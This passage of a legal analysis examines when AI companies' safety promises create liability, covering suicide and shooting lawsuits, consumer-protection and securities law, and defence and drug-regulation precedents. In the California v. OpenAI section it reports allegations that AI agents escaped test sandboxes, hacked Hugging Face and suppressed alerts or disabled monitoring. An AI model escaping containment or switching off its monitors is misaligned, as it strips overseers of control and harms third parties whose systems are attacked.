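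Someone may also be able to rely on a contract between other people. Courts let a third party enforce a contract if the parties intended to give that person a benefit they could claim. A student might qualify if the district's contract stated that the filter was meant to protect students and that students could enforce the promise. A stranger who happens to be safer because of the filter probably wouldn't.

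Most public safety pledges fit neither doctrine well. Neither the White House accord nor Anthropic's Roadmap goals are worded as firm promises, so it would be hard to show that anyone reasonably gave up other protection because of them. If a company's statement was false, an injured person may do better with a consumer-protection claim, or an investor with a securities claim.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

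The lawsuits against OpenAI show how these rules apply to real safeguards. Edelson (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm, says it filed the first wrongful-death suit against the company in August 2025, on behalf of Matthew and Maria Raine. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

The family's amended complaint alleges that OpenAI's earlier guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in 2024 the company replaced this rule with an instruction to keep the conversation going. If that is true, the case resembles *Erie* in one respect, because OpenAI weakened a protection it had already provided. But to use the undertaking rule, the family would still have to show reliance or a greater risk, and Adam's parents may never have known about the old guideline. A more direct argument is that the new instruction made ChatGPT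 itself dangerous.

OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its answer to the complaint, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its protections, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

On 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls within a month. It kept that promise, releasing them before the end of September, but this was more than five months after Adam's death. The quick release suggests that OpenAI could have built the controls earlier, which is the inference a later-repairs rule is meant to keep from the jury.

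Because the Raines sued in state court, California's version of the rule applies, and it is narrower than the federal one. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that the rule doesn't cover strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The Raines pleaded both strict liability and negligence, so a jury might be allowed to consider the parental controls on the strict liability claim but have to ignore them on the negligence claim.

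Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a California state court combined a lawsuit over the murder-suicide with a dozen others against OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a related suit even though the state case covered the same events. That ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

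### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. In 2025, OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account that June without telling the police, and she opened another.

Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). They allege that two employees who reviewed the shooter's first account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat didn't meet its threshold for a referral. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote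 that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

OpenAI had safeguards in place in the Tumbler Ridge case. It detected the conversations, reviewed them and banned the user, so the dispute is mainly about what it should have done next. A plaintiff bringing an undertaking claim would argue that detection and review are a service that protects the public, and that OpenAI performed it carelessly. OpenAI could answer that nobody in the town relied on its reviewers, and that banning the user left the town no worse off than if it had never looked at the conversations.

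The plaintiffs also make arguments that do not depend on a broken promise. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California decision that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. A complaint quoted by Michigan Public alleges that the GPT-4o model was defective because OpenAI designed it to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts.

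On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the cases. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) adds that OpenAI calls ChatGPT an online service rather than a product, which would defeat the product-liability claims. OpenAI also says that her daily use had fallen from about 30 messages to about three by November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Those facts could make this attack harder to foresee, but they don't settle whether OpenAI should have reported the earlier threats.

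After the shooting, OpenAI promised to improve its referrals to police and its detection of banned users who return. In April, the company said it had "already strengthened" these safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. Reporting on the province's lawsuit in September, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) said the promised reforms never arrived. That allegation conflicts with OpenAI's statement, and no court has resolved it.

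Promises made after the shooting can't have caused it. Rule 407 would generally stop the plaintiffs from using improvements made afterward to prove negligence, unless OpenAI disputed that it could have made them earlier. The rule wouldn't exclude the June 2025 account review, which took place eight months before the attack and is much stronger evidence of what the company knew.

The court hasn't yet decided whether the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in California. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that courts in British Columbia are better placed to judge local issues such as policing and mental-health care. The families reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that British Columbia's rules could leave some of them with little compensation. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due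 to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 17 December. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (CityNews, 2026) reports that on 3 December she refused to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The court is due to release the logs on 8 December.

### Should following a safety law protect a developer?

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence, so a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. Some lawmakers want to give AI developers firmer protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers publish specified documents about their models. California's SB 813, proposed the same year, would have given developers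 legal protection if an approved private body certified them.

Supporters of a liability shield reasonably object that almost any missing safeguard looks obvious after a disaster, and that juries in different states may expect different things. A developer that knows which steps will protect it in court can budget for them, and it may accept more outside inspection to get that protection. Regulators may also understand the technology better than a jury does.

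The objection to making compliance a full defence is that current state laws let developers choose their own safeguards, so a developer could in effect write its own immunity. A law that only required companies to follow their own thresholds for reporting to the police could create a similar problem. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

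The objection is weaker when a regulator sets the standard and an independent party tests the safeguard. A statute could then presume that a developer whose safeguard passed took reasonable care against the danger tested, while letting victims show that the company hid a weakness or ignored a new one. Under this presumption, the company in the invented case would gain some protection in July, once its filter had passed, but none against claims by the people poisoned in April.

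## When a safety promise becomes a false statement

The people poisoned in April have to prove that the missing filter caused their injuries, but a government agency that sues over a deceptive statement usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. It has to show that the company told people something untrue or misleading. For a promised safeguard, that depends largely on whether the company said the safeguard was already in place or said it would be added later.

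### "We do", "we will" and "we aim to"

Anyone with access to an AI system can check the claim "Our filter screens every request." It is harder in January to call "Our filter will be running by July" false. But a promise also tells listeners what the speaker intends, and that intention is a fact the speaker can misrepresent. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying in the prospectus that it would expand the business when they really wanted it to pay off debts. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and the court held the directors liable for deceit.

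California's Civil Code likewise treats "a promise, made without any intention of performing it" as a form of deceit. To prove that the company never meant to meet its date, a victim would need evidence beyond the missed date itself, such as a message in which the chief executive tells staff to announce the July filter but assign nobody to build it.

An honest promise can also become a false statement if someone repeats it after the company stops expecting to keep it. Suppose the engineers report in May that the filter can't be ready before December. If a salesperson who has read their report still tells customers in June that the filter will be ready in July, the statement is false.

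Carelessness matters more for statements about the present than for promises. In California, a customer who relied on a careless statement that the filter was running may be able to recover damages. But the state's courts don't recognise a claim for a negligent false promise, such as a careless promise that the filter will run by July (*Tarmann v. State Farm*, 1991).

| What the company says in January | What would make it false |
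|---|---|
| "Our filter screens every request" | Some requests bypass the filter |
| "Our filter will be running by July" | The company doesn't intend or expect to meet the date |
| "We aim to have a filter running by July" | Nobody is trying to build one |
| "We are committed to biological safety" | Almost nothing that a court could test |

### Consumer protection

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

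Under this test, a statement can be deceptive even if it is literally true. In March, the invented company tells a customer that it has "a plan for biological misuse". The statement is deceptive if reasonable customers would take it to mean that some protection is already running, and would choose differently if they knew it wasn't. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims about their products at the time they make the claims. A July date that nobody had checked with the engineers could lack that basis, even if the chief executive believed it.

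The Act's separate test for unfairness doesn't depend on what the company said. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC used both tests against the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment details for more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham's privacy policy had described "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls. The FTC alleged that Wyndham's hotels stored card numbers in readable text and that the company allowed easily guessed passwords.

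In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC's unfairness claim go ahead. It criticized a company that attracts customers with a privacy policy and then "fails to make good on that promise by investing inadequate resources in cybersecurity". Wyndham settled later that year, so no court finally decided whether its policy was deceptive. It paid no fine, but the policy it had voluntarily posted on its website led to annual security audits under a 20-year order that a court could enforce.

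California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans business practices that are fraudulent, unlawful or unfair. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the company didn't intend to. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. Courts use several tests of unfairness, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, but the attorney general can sue without showing that anyone has.

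### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Reuters, this was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks that the company's AI agents carried out, including the July attack on Hugging Face.

The deception claim in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns what OpenAI told the public about its testing. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight", and that it repeatedly claimed to have appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and sandboxes (sealed test environments) strong enough to hold the models.

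The state alleges that during training and testing, OpenAI left out or removed protections that it puts on its released models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

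These are mostly claims of the "we do this" kind, which are the easiest to prove false. I think the missing monitoring is a stronger basis for the case than the missing filters. Testers often have a good reason to turn filters off, because they want to see what a model can do without them. But turning them off makes monitoring and containment more important, and an attack that goes unnoticed for days is hard to reconcile with a claim of constant oversight.

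OpenAI's exact words will matter, and "strict control" and "constant oversight" are the state's summary of them in the introduction to its complaint. If the company promised safeguards only for released models, it can argue that it said nothing false about testing. The state could reply that most people would take a general claim about safeguards "throughout development" to cover experimental models too.

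OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A company that catches an escaping agent within minutes might still be exercising oversight, so the state will need details, which it accuses OpenAI of withholding. The state received "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

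According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites a report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a company says "we monitor our agents", the statement may be true when it's published and false a week later because an agent has switched the monitor off. Under the UCL, not knowing this wouldn't necessarily excuse the company.

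#### Whether the state relies on SB 53

California did not bring a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with public nuisances. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another law is an "unlawful" practice under the UCL, but Reuters, the Associated Press and IBTimes UK mention no SB 53 violation in their accounts.

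The UCL is also easier to use here, because it lacks SB 53's good-faith exemption and covers misleading statements on any subject. Still, in February a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without following its own framework, according to Fortune (2026).

#### The nuisance claim and the orders sought

The state's other claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the testing exposes companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users to more danger than its benefits to society can justify. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so a company that had never described its testing could still face it.

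California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. The state can use OpenAI's warnings about AI cyberattacks to show that the company knew of the danger. But OpenAI can argue that nuisance law is a poor way to regulate software testing, and courts elsewhere have been wary of extending it. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to opioid marketing.

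California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and make its testing safe. It also wants the company to return money it gained through unfair competition, surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the judge counted misleading communications instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, calculated by counting misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

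OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. Pusateri said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, adds that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and found no other incident as severe.

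The point about other labs may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim if it shows that careful companies had the same trouble. It is a weak answer to the deception claim, because a rival's failures don't make OpenAI's statements about its own oversight true. Safeguards added since July don't make earlier statements true either, though they could persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary.

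No court has ruled on the allegations. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, says a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, or the exchange of evidence before trial could give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that fuller account. Myrow also reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation.

Other plaintiffs are using similar laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the coordinated but separate suits that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed against OpenAI on 14 October. Those suits are about harm to ChatGPT users, especially children. In November, four nonprofits drew up the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google,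 Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property.

### What investors can sue over

Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue over its safety claims too. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal ban on securities fraud, they can challenge a false statement made almost anywhere, including in a blog post. They must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused them a loss. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter but covers only the registration statement, which a company files before selling shares and which includes the prospectus. The company can be liable for a material error there even if it was an honest mistake.

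In 1995, Congress gave companies extra protection for predictions. The safe harbor for forward-looking statements covers management's "plans and objectives", so it could cover a promise to add a filter in July. It protects a company in a private lawsuit if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Many courts apply this protection even if the speaker knew the prediction was false. Without the warnings, the company is still protected unless investors prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

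The safe harbor doesn't cover statements about the present, even when they share a sentence with a prediction. If a company says "we have finished the filter and will switch it on in July", the claim that the filter is finished isn't protected. The safe harbor also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public, and investors have little history by which to judge its forecasts. An IPO company can still argue, under an older doctrine developed by judges, that its specific warnings kept a prediction from being misleading.

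A company's warning can be misleading if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its warnings about security risks had not materially changed, although it had already discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. A federal appeals court let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't warn that its filter "could be delayed" if its engineers have already said it will be late.

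#### Vague optimism and the BP case

Courts also dismiss claims over statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. "Safety is our highest priority" usually counts as puffery. When investors sued Hewlett-Packard because its chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, a federal appeals court held in 2017 that such a code expresses aspirations. The judges reasoned that if every breach made the code a false statement, almost any corporate wrongdoing would become securities fraud.

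The American securities regulator's case against the software company SolarWinds shows that a court can treat vague assurances differently from specific statements about existing safeguards. Russian hackers had used the company's software to reach many of its customers. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed claims based on upbeat press releases, blog posts and podcasts, but allowed a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website that described its access controls and password rules as already in place. The regulator dropped the case in 2025, before that claim went to trial.

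BP's investors sued over something closer to a promised safeguard. In 2005 an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel recommended sweeping changes. BP then told investors that it was making progress on those recommendations and introducing a new safety management system across its operations. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people. Investors alleged that BP had overstated its progress and that the new system didn't cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon.

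The judge dismissed many of the claims but let investors pursue some of the more specific ones, including those about how far the system reached. So a company may be legally protected when it says it is improving safety, but not when it overstates where those improvements apply.

Proving a loss was harder. In 2014 the judge refused to let investors sue as a group over BP's statements before the explosion, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. One difficulty was that some investors might have paid the same price for the shares even if they had known that the risk of an accident was higher. The judge did allow a group claim over BP's later statements about how much oil was leaking, which BP settled for $175 million. This suggests that investors may struggle to recover money for an overstated safeguard even when they can show that the statement was misleading.

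### Anthropic's delay in two documents

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had disclosed before the listing that it was delaying training its next model, and Amodei wrote about the delay again on 30 November. The blog Tech Trenches, a sharp critic of the company, quotes both accounts.

| | Registration statement, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
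| Length of the delay | "for more than a month" | "by at least six weeks, from November to January" |
| Purpose | Better protection against theft of model weights | Better protection of weights, and better alignment |
| Context | A list of risks to investors, including slower progress than competitors and lost revenue | An argument that AI developers should slow down |
| Main rule for investors' claims | Section 11, which can cover honest mistakes | Rule 10b-5, which requires knowledge or recklessness |

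Tech Trenches describes this as "Same fact, two audiences." The tone changes, but that doesn't make either account false. Six weeks is more than a month, and a delay can reduce danger while also costing money. Anthropic could have left out the essay's added reason, alignment, in October or decided on it later. Investors would have a better case if the two documents contradicted each other, for example if Anthropic had told the public it was waiting for better security and told investors it was waiting for chips.

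Anthropic also avoided the mistake in the Alphabet case by telling investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay training, instead of warning that it might have to. This was a statement about the past, so the IPO exclusion made little difference to it. The exclusion matters more for any predictions in the same document about when training would start or how well Anthropic's new security would work.

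It is less clear whether the safe harbor covers the essay. Amodei published it when Anthropic was already listed, but only eleven days after trading began. Dealers generally must supply a prospectus for 25 days after an IPO of this kind, so an investor could argue that the essay was still connected with the offering. Even if it wasn't, the fullest protection would require warnings alongside the predictions.

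Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't check the pause, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It still reasonably infers that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The essay alone would be weaker evidence, because its author has more freedom to be wrong. Neither the essay nor the prospectus shows that the weights are any safer.

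In the essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If an engineer breaks that rule on the tenth day, that doesn't make the November promise false, provided that Anthropic meant it. But if Anthropic then tells investors that it waited the full 14 days, that statement is false. Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't provide for an outside check or a published log, so investors might never find out.

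### What these rules reward

A precise claim about the present is risky only for a company that can't back it up. Suppose telling a school district "the filter is screening your students' requests" would win a contract worth $2 million. If the filter isn't running, and there is a one-in-four chance of being caught and paying $20 million, the lie has an expected cost of $5 million, more than the contract is worth. A company with a working filter can make the same claim at little risk. The threat of liability therefore gives the district some reason to believe the claim, because a company with a working filter is much more likely to make it than one without.

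"We are committed to student safety" costs both companies almost nothing, so it gives the district no way to tell them apart.

The rules give companies a reason to hedge about safeguards that don't exist yet. Saying "We aim to have a filter by July, although technical problems could delay it" may bring nearly as much good publicity as a firm promise, with much less legal risk. Such a warning is useful when it is accurate. But a company can add the same warning to a date its engineers expect to meet and to one they consider hopeless, and the public will have trouble telling them apart.

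An established company that publishes nothing about its unbuilt filter generally faces less risk of a deception claim than one that announces an honest date and misses it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A company going public can't rely on silence in the same way, because its registration statement must disclose material risks. Silence also doesn't defeat a claim about conduct, such as California's nuisance claim.

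A customer can change that calculation by asking whether the safeguard is already in place. If the school district asks in writing whether the filter is screening its students' requests today, the company can't safely answer by describing its plans. If the company refuses to answer, the district would have good reason to keep its own screening.

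## What happened in other industries that gave credit for promises

American agencies had to decide how much credit to give promised protections long before AI developers began publishing safety frameworks. Defence contractors promised computer security they didn't yet have, drug companies promised trials, builders promised new wetlands, and states and landowners promised to look after rare animals. In all four cases, the government gave these promises a lot of credit at first and later tightened the terms.

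### Security plans at defence contractors

Since October 2016, American defence contracts have required companies that hold sensitive but unclassified military information to meet 110 security requirements. The list comes from NIST, a federal standards agency, and covers matters such as passwords, activity logs and locked doors. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), contractors had to "implement or develop a plan to implement" each one. A company with a written plan to install a control therefore satisfied the rule as fully as one that had installed it.

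The *NIST Requirement Notice*, which summarises these duties, says the plan must describe when and how the contractor will meet each unfinished requirement. DIBCAC (2020), the Pentagon's assessment centre for contractors, gives 31 December 2017 as the compliance deadline, but a contractor with a plan could still be missing controls after that date.

Between 2018 and 2023, the DoD Office of Inspector General published five audits covering 29 contractors, and all five found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance with cybersecurity requirements. Four also found that contractors weren't enforcing strong passwords or a second login step. The office's 2022 audit of ten research contractors found that five had no automated controls on removable media such as USB drives, and one had no plan for responding to an attack.

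These audits don't give a completion rate for the plans, because the auditors looked for weaknesses at selected contractors and didn't follow each promised control to its due date. The audits do show that for years the government couldn't have known the rate either. Government officials were also slow to act on the auditors' recommendations about oversight, 24 of which were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

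#### A score that ignores plans

The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) introduced a scoring method that took effect that November. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each missing control, depending on how much damage its absence could do. Because many controls are worth more than one point, the score can fall to −203.

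eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the current version of the method, scores a control that isn't running as "NOT MET" even if the contractor has a plan for it. Only two controls can earn partial credit, and both earn it only for protection that already works. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity. A contractor that has it only for administrators and people logging in remotely loses three points instead of five, because those accounts are the most dangerous for an attacker to take over.

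Suppose an invented contractor has nine gaps and a sincere plan to close every one.

| Gap | Points lost | May the contractor close it after winning the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| No logs of activity on its systems | 5 | No |
| Multi-factor authentication for administrators and remote users only | 3 | No |
| Encryption that works but lacks federal validation | 3 | Yes |
| Six smaller gaps, such as screens that don't lock when idle | 6 | Yes |

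The contractor loses 17 points and scores 93. Its nine plans would have made it compliant under the original rule. The 2020 rule required it to report its score, but the score alone didn't disqualify it, because the Pentagon had said there would be no passing score (PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*).

The last column of the table comes from a later programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its designers first meant to accept no plans. Inside Cybersecurity describes plans of action as a new feature of the revised version, CMMC 2.0, and quotes an official saying that some requirements would be mandatory and that contractors would need a minimum score. Under the resulting rule, as set out in eCFR, a contractor gets "conditional" status if it scores at least 88 points, 80% of the maximum, and each remaining gap is worth only one point, with an exception for unvalidated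 encryption. Five one-point controls cannot be left as gaps, including escorting visitors and keeping records of who enters the building.

The invented contractor scores 93, which is above the minimum, but it still fails because its missing logs and incomplete authentication are too serious to defer. If it fixes both before the assessment, its score rises to 101 and it gets conditional status. Under the rule's point values, contractors can defer only 47 of the 110 requirements, and never more than 22 points' worth at a time.

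Under the 2025 contracting rule, published in the Federal Register, a company with conditional status can win a contract, but a further assessment must confirm within 180 days that the company has closed every gap. Otherwise the status expires, the company can't win new contracts at that level for the system concerned, and the government can use its ordinary remedies for breach on the contracts it has already awarded.

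Under the rule, a working control that develops a fault still counts as met while the contractor follows a documented plan and shows progress on the fix, but a control that the contractor is still installing for the first time doesn't count. The July filter would therefore get full credit during a short repair in October but none in March, while engineers were still building it. That seems right to me, provided the repair is short, because a company that has already run a filter has shown that it can.

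Some contractors' lawyers wanted the Pentagon to accept more plans in place of finished controls. Law360's *How DOD Can Improve Flexibility Under Proposed Cyber Rule* proposed letting any contractor that scored 88 defer any control, which would help keep smaller suppliers in the market. The lawyers accepted that five-point controls matter, but thought the Pentagon should also consider how companies were working to improve. However, a total score is a poor measure of safety when one missing control can let an attacker in. Under this proposal, a contractor could lack four of the most important controls, score 90 and start receiving military data.

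#### Penn State's dates

The government has also used the False Claims Act against contractors whose plans were not genuine. The Act penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for public money and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. In 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, Penn State settled allegations covering 15 contracts and subcontracts between 2018 and 2023. The university had reported scores that showed certain controls were missing. The government alleged that Penn State misrepresented when it would install them and "did not pursue plans of action to do so".

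Penn State had disclosed the gaps, so the alleged falsehood was in the promise. The whistleblower, a former chief information officer at one of its laboratories, received $250,000. No court decided whether the allegations were true, and the university said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (*Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims It Failed to Comply*).

A larger settlement involved a company that allegedly had not even made the plans. In November 2026 the aerospace firm ILC agreed to pay $13 million, the most the government has recovered in a cybersecurity case of this kind, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). The government alleged that one part of the business would have scored −59, which means it lacked controls worth 169 points, or at least 34 controls. ILC did not admit liability,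 and its parent company said it had resolved the problems before settling (Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*).

#### The suspended checks

Outside assessors were due to begin certifying many of the contractors on 10 November 2026, which would have brought much closer inspection of their promises. The War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, suspended that phase in July. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers had to remove the outside assessments from their contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The suspension was still in place at the time of a congressional hearing on 18 November.

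The Department of War kept the self-assessments. A contractor that assesses itself also does its own check at the end of the 180 days, so the company certifies that it kept its own promise. A false certificate can still lead to a lawsuit, but both cases above depended on an insider coming forward.

In a survey of 302 contractors that MeriTalk covered, the average self-reported score rose from −25 in 2022 to −12 in 2024 and 51 in 2026. Over the same period, contractors became less confident that their scores were accurate, and only 65% were confident in 2026. A vendor commissioned the survey and a third of respondents had not submitted a score, so it is weak evidence of how much security improved. But it suggests that self-reported scores can rise without becoming more credible.

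Cost was the main reason for the suspension. The Pentagon cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor, and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). He wanted the government to keep the standard but apply it to less information, by marking more carefully what needs protection, and said the Pentagon's reform task force had reached the same conclusion. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force has outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

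These costs matter less for AI because a developer large enough to need a framework under California law can afford an assessment that would bankrupt a machine shop.

### Drugs approved before the final trials

In drug regulation, companies can get credit for evidence they promise to collect later. Normally a company must show that its drug helps patients before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets it sell the drug. Since 1992 the FDA has also granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious illnesses based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. In exchange, the company promises to run a further "confirmatory" trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

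The FDA adopted this bargain during the AIDS epidemic, and the argument for it is strong. Someone with a fatal disease may die before the last trial ends, and a drug approved early that turns out to work will have saved lives in the meantime.

Many of the promised trials ran late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 104 drug applications whose confirmatory trials were incomplete. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with a trial more than five years overdue. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials. Some of that money may have bought effective treatment, but neither patients nor the government could tell how much.

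Completed trials often failed to show that the drugs helped patients. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Later trials showed that patients lived longer or better in 20 of the 46. The FDA nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes based on another indirect measure. Companies withdrew 10, and the remaining seven were still unresolved after a median of more than six years.

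A drug could stay on the market for years after its promised trial failed. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, the promised trial, with about 1,700 women, showed that it didn't work. The manufacturer contested its removal, and doctors could still prescribe it until the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023.

The incentives explain much of the delay. Once a drug is on sale, the company earns money from it however long the trial takes, and a bad result can end those sales. Enrolling volunteers also becomes harder, because patients can get the drug from their doctor without the risk of being assigned to a comparison group. Until 2022 the FDA's main recourse was to threaten to withdraw approval, but withdrawing approval for a drug people were taking was slow and unpopular.

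In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. The FDA must set the terms of the trial, including milestones and a target completion date, by the date of approval, and companies must report their progress about every six months. The law also makes failing to pursue the trial with due diligence a violation in itself and sets out a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

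In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally consider a trial "under way" if the company had a realistic completion date, had started enrolling patients, and was making enough progress that timely completion was likely. In the terms used for the July filter, the trial should be past the promise and design stages but need not be finished.

The agency used this approach in March 2024, when it declined to approve Regeneron's odronextamab for two kinds of lymphoma. Regeneron said the only obstacle was that enrolment in the confirmatory trials had not got far enough. Under the old practice, the company might have sold the drug and recruited more patients later, but now it had to recruit them first.

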